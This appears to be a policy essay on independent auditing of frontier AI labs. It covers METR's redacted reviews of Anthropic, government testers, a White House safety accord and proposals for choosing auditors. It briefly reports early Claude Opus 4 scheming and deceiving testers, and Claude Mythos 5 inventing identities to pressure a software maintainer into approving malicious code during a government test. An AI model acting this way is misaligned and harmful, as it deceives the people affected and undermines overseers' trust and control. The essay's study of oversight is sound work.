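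Only records and interviews can settle most claims about training data or a company's conduct. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording wasn't false, but nobody who saw only the public version could have known how close the estimate was to two.

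Outside testers and auditors can get one kind of access without the others. METR saw extensive records at Anthropic in autumn 2026, but, according to Brinsa, it neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack also had access to records but not to the main model.

Developers worry that giving auditors deep access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can work in a secure room or through restricted remote tools, under a legal duty of confidence, without taking a copy of the model. The worry is still reasonable, because auditors can be attacked too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys, which was for models that were already public. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes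 they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

### Who tests models now, and on what terms

By May 2026 CAISI, the American government's tester, had agreements with five developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated deals from 2024. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release but do not oblige developers to follow its advice.

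CAISI has published an evaluation of a model from DeepSeek. It didn't need permission, because DeepSeek lets anyone download the model's weights. It would be harder for CAISI to publish a harsh verdict on a company whose cooperation it needs for the next model. CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. Axios reports that Chris Fall's predecessor as director, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job after four days.

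Britain's AI Security Institute has public money and considerable technical experience, but it too depends on developers' goodwill. In a written answer on 3 December, a minister told MPs that the institute maintains "strong relationships" with developers and continues to test the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The institute's short examination of Astra shows the weakness of that arrangement, since a tester that has to fit into a developer's launch schedule may run out of time.

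METR documents its terms better than any other private tester, printing them at the top of its reports. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of that section of the company's August report. The most ambitious of the three, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

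| METR's work at Anthropic | What it could see | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | The model for ten business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
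| Research speed, 5 November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had, and whether it mattered |

The terms improved a lot in two months. Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk.

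METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic under the older terms. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along lines the two had already discussed. An outside review can therefore improve a company's reasoning even when the company invited the review.

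In an earlier example, Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, tried an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic kept working on the model and released a later version. The public learned of the warning because Anthropic chose to include it in the model's system card (2025), and a less forthcoming developer could have left it out.

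### What the redactions cost the reader

METR's November report is the best case for studying what is lost to confidentiality, because METR described what it could not publish. METR devoted the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

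| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The estimates in the third row range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed. A year's progress would take about eleven months at the low end and about four months at the high end. Few people would change a policy over the low estimate. Brinsa notes that METR found most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so readers cannot tell from the published benchmarks which is right.

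METR had other evidence to help it choose, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. Because of the redactions, no one can find out whether a second group of experts would have read it differently.

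The same applies to the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, with substantial uncertainty, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The cause matters for policy because a speedup that comes from hiring good researchers will probably level off, while one that comes from models helping to build better models could lead to further speedups.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. That is credible, since a measure of which techniques are working would show rivals much of how to make the same progress. But Anthropic alone decided what was too sensitive, and evidence of very fast progress is both the most useful to rivals and the most relevant to the public. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

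METR did at least have the right to say where information was missing and whether it mattered. Earlier in the year, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no important evidence had been redacted except where noted. Such statements let readers give the conclusions more weight, which is a good reason to make them a standard condition of every audit.

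A company can also narrow what an assessment covers. Midway through the autumn work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR had reached no conclusion by then, so there was nothing to redact, and readers know about the cancelled check only because METR disclosed it.

METR's separate review of the August risk report, published the same day, had fewer such problems. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader can act on that finding without seeing every number, for instance by asking what the company does once a model crosses the threshold.

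On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report so that MPs could see the missing evidence. Anthropic refused on 4 December but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold the evidence from a committee that would see it in private.

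Byrne is right that a good reason not to publish something is not always a reason to withhold it from officials. But Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks, and a committee of MPs would struggle to interpret estimates that specialists disagreed about. The AI Security Institute could read the full version and tell the committee whether it agrees with METR, which would give Parliament a second opinion without circulating the details.

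### An unpublished framework

The White House has been even more secretive about its own testing plans. On 2 June 2026 the administration gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. In early August it said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

Under the framework described in the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework should set rules on confidentiality, security and the protection of intellectual property during that time, and identify "trusted partners" who also get early access. The tests of hacking ability and the threshold for which models are covered are classified.

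Classifying the test questions makes sense because they need protection, but it is harder to see why the public can't read the confidentiality rules or know which partners get early access. Because the threshold is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company that releases a model without government testing declined to take part or was never asked. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". The order rules out using the framework as a compulsory licence.

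### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behavior, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

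The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what SpaceX (which now signs for xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
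| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. A company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, which these companies have reason to take seriously after June's export-control order.

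The commitments also leave most of the important details open:

- They do not define an auditor. METR, a consultancy and an accounting firm might all qualify.
- They set no minimum access, so an auditor could read a few documents and never touch a model.
- They fix a date for hiring the auditor but, as Stan notes, none for finishing the work.
- They do not require anyone to publish the result, or to disclose what a company removed from it.
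- They let each company write the standards for its own controls, a month after it hires the auditor who is supposed to check them.

The last of these could matter most, because an auditor who checks a company against its own standard can honestly report full compliance with a weak one. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House did name one aim for the controls, which is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after the breaches of 2026, and an auditor could use a company's logs to check whether it is being met.

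Some of these gaps may close. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force began 120 days of work in October and commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability". For now, the country is sticking to self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

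Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as public companies hire the accountants who check their books. In both cases, an auditor who is too strict may not be hired again.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high pollution potential to commission a private audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

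The economists studied 473 plants and randomly moved 233 of them to a different auditing system. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing its own, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

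Under the old system, the audits were highly unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. But the plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't cleanly show how much each one contributed.

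People who depend on a client for their next job tend to find what the client wants. This main lesson from Gujarat applies to AI, but the details carry over less well. An engineer can measure smoke with an instrument and compare it with a legal limit, but experts still disagree about how to measure a model's danger. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors to assign among them, while the accord has six companies, and very few groups could examine a frontier model properly. Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, which gave plants a reason to clean up once the readings became accurate, whereas a company that does badly in an audit under the accord faces no such punishment.

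Two of the reforms could still work. Companies could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors, even if only a handful are available. Repeat checks would be even easier, since a second team could rerun a random sample of an auditor's tests, or read the redacted evidence and report whether it supports the conclusion.

METR avoids the problem of fees by not charging any, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for its autumn work. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its other partners. But METR depends on companies for access, as the auditors in Gujarat depended on them for fees. Bot Mutiny reports METR's admission that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had also discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. That is the right way to handle such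 a conflict, which will keep arising while the same few people are qualified both to work at AI companies and to test their models.

Anthropic has a rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. Accenture's work as an evaluator tests that rule, because Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers. It may well keep the two roles separate, but readers of its evaluations will want to know how it does so.

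Someone other than a company's managers could also choose the auditor. At Anthropic, this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect the board and has no financial stake in the company. The trust can request an outside review of the August risk report, but it had not done so when thezvi reviewed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He urged the trust to request one next time.

### Four proposals

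People who want more outside checking disagree about who should do it. The main proposals differ in how they would keep checkers independent, protect secrets and find enough skilled people.

| Proposal | Independence | Secrecy | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded audits of frontier developers | Disclosed ties, standard contracts and limits on moving between auditor and client | Deep access for auditors, with a redacted report for the public | Start with modest audits while the profession grows |
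| Licensed private verifiers | The state can revoke a verifier's licence | Verifiers see the files, and the state sees less | Let private bodies pay competitive salaries |
| Protection for good-faith researchers | Companies do not choose the researchers | Researchers get only the access other users have | Draw on anyone able to find a flaw |
| Government inspectors | Public funding and legal powers | Official duties of confidence | Recruit from companies that pay far more |

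Brundage and colleagues, whose institute AVERI promotes audits, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much on trust. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, rather than the top levels, which need techniques that don't exist yet.

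The levels would be useful even without a law, because a customer could learn something from the level, while an announcement that a company has "hired an external auditor" could describe almost anything. The levels do less about incentives, because a company that picks and pays its auditor can still prefer a lenient one. Standard contracts help only if every serious auditor insists on them.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage, which gives them a strong reason to volunteer. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed a Californian bill with a similar approval process.

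It also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient verifier, and gives verifiers a reason to compete for their business, much as in Gujarat. Supporters rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. But the attorney general would need experts to recognise a careless certificate, so the state would still have to hire some skilled people. The legal defence is the riskiest part, because an injured person could lose a case over a verifier's mistake, and the developer would have less reason to fix a danger that the verifier had missed.

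The third proposal, which is much cheaper, is for companies to promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed this in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argued that developers' terms of use discourage honest research, because someone who probes a model's safeguards can lose their account or face a lawsuit. A legislature could make such a promise binding.

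This would give testers the most independence, since the company would neither choose them nor edit what they write. It would also help find problems that one team didn't think to test for, because thousands of people can try more things. But it would reveal nothing about training data, unreleased models, or what a company knew and when. The law would also have to distinguish researchers from attackers claiming to be researchers, for example by requiring people to report a flaw privately before publishing it.

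Government inspectors are the only ones in the table who could get access without the company's consent. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model, and Anthropic wants an American agency to have the power to block a release. Unlike METR, an inspector with legal powers need not worry about losing access after a critical report. Such an inspector can also hold the secrets that Anthropic would not send to Parliament.

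Government inspectors face pressure from politicians. CAISI's staff have reportedly had to brief a White House office informally, and a government that is promoting its own AI industry may not want bad news about it. Inspectors are also short of staff, with only forty people at the AI Office having worked on AI safety. METR, which works with AI companies, also gives that office technical help and works with the British institute, so regulators and companies draw on some of the same few experts. Official testers also make mistakes. During a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

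The proposals are fairly compatible because each suits a different kind of claim. Independent researchers can test the safeguards on a released model. Private auditors, preferably paid from a common fund, can check whether a company followed its own procedures. Inspectors are most needed for unreleased models and for evidence too sensitive to share with a private firm whose staff may later join a rival developer.

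Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports outside checks but doubts that any are ready for the hardest question, the risk of losing control of a model. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is scientifically premature, because companies do not make precise claims about this risk and nobody has a settled way to measure it. An auditor's private verdict, she argues, would only replace the company's judgement with the auditor's. If experts can't agree on what the evidence means, it needs to be public so that more of them can work on it.

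Her objection is strong against an audit that certifies a model as safe, but much weaker against one that establishes facts. An auditor can find out which version of a model a company tested, whether staff saw an alert and how long they took to act on it. In its card for Astra, OpenAI reports that it paused internal work that broke its rules but omits how many times, which anyone with access to the records could count.
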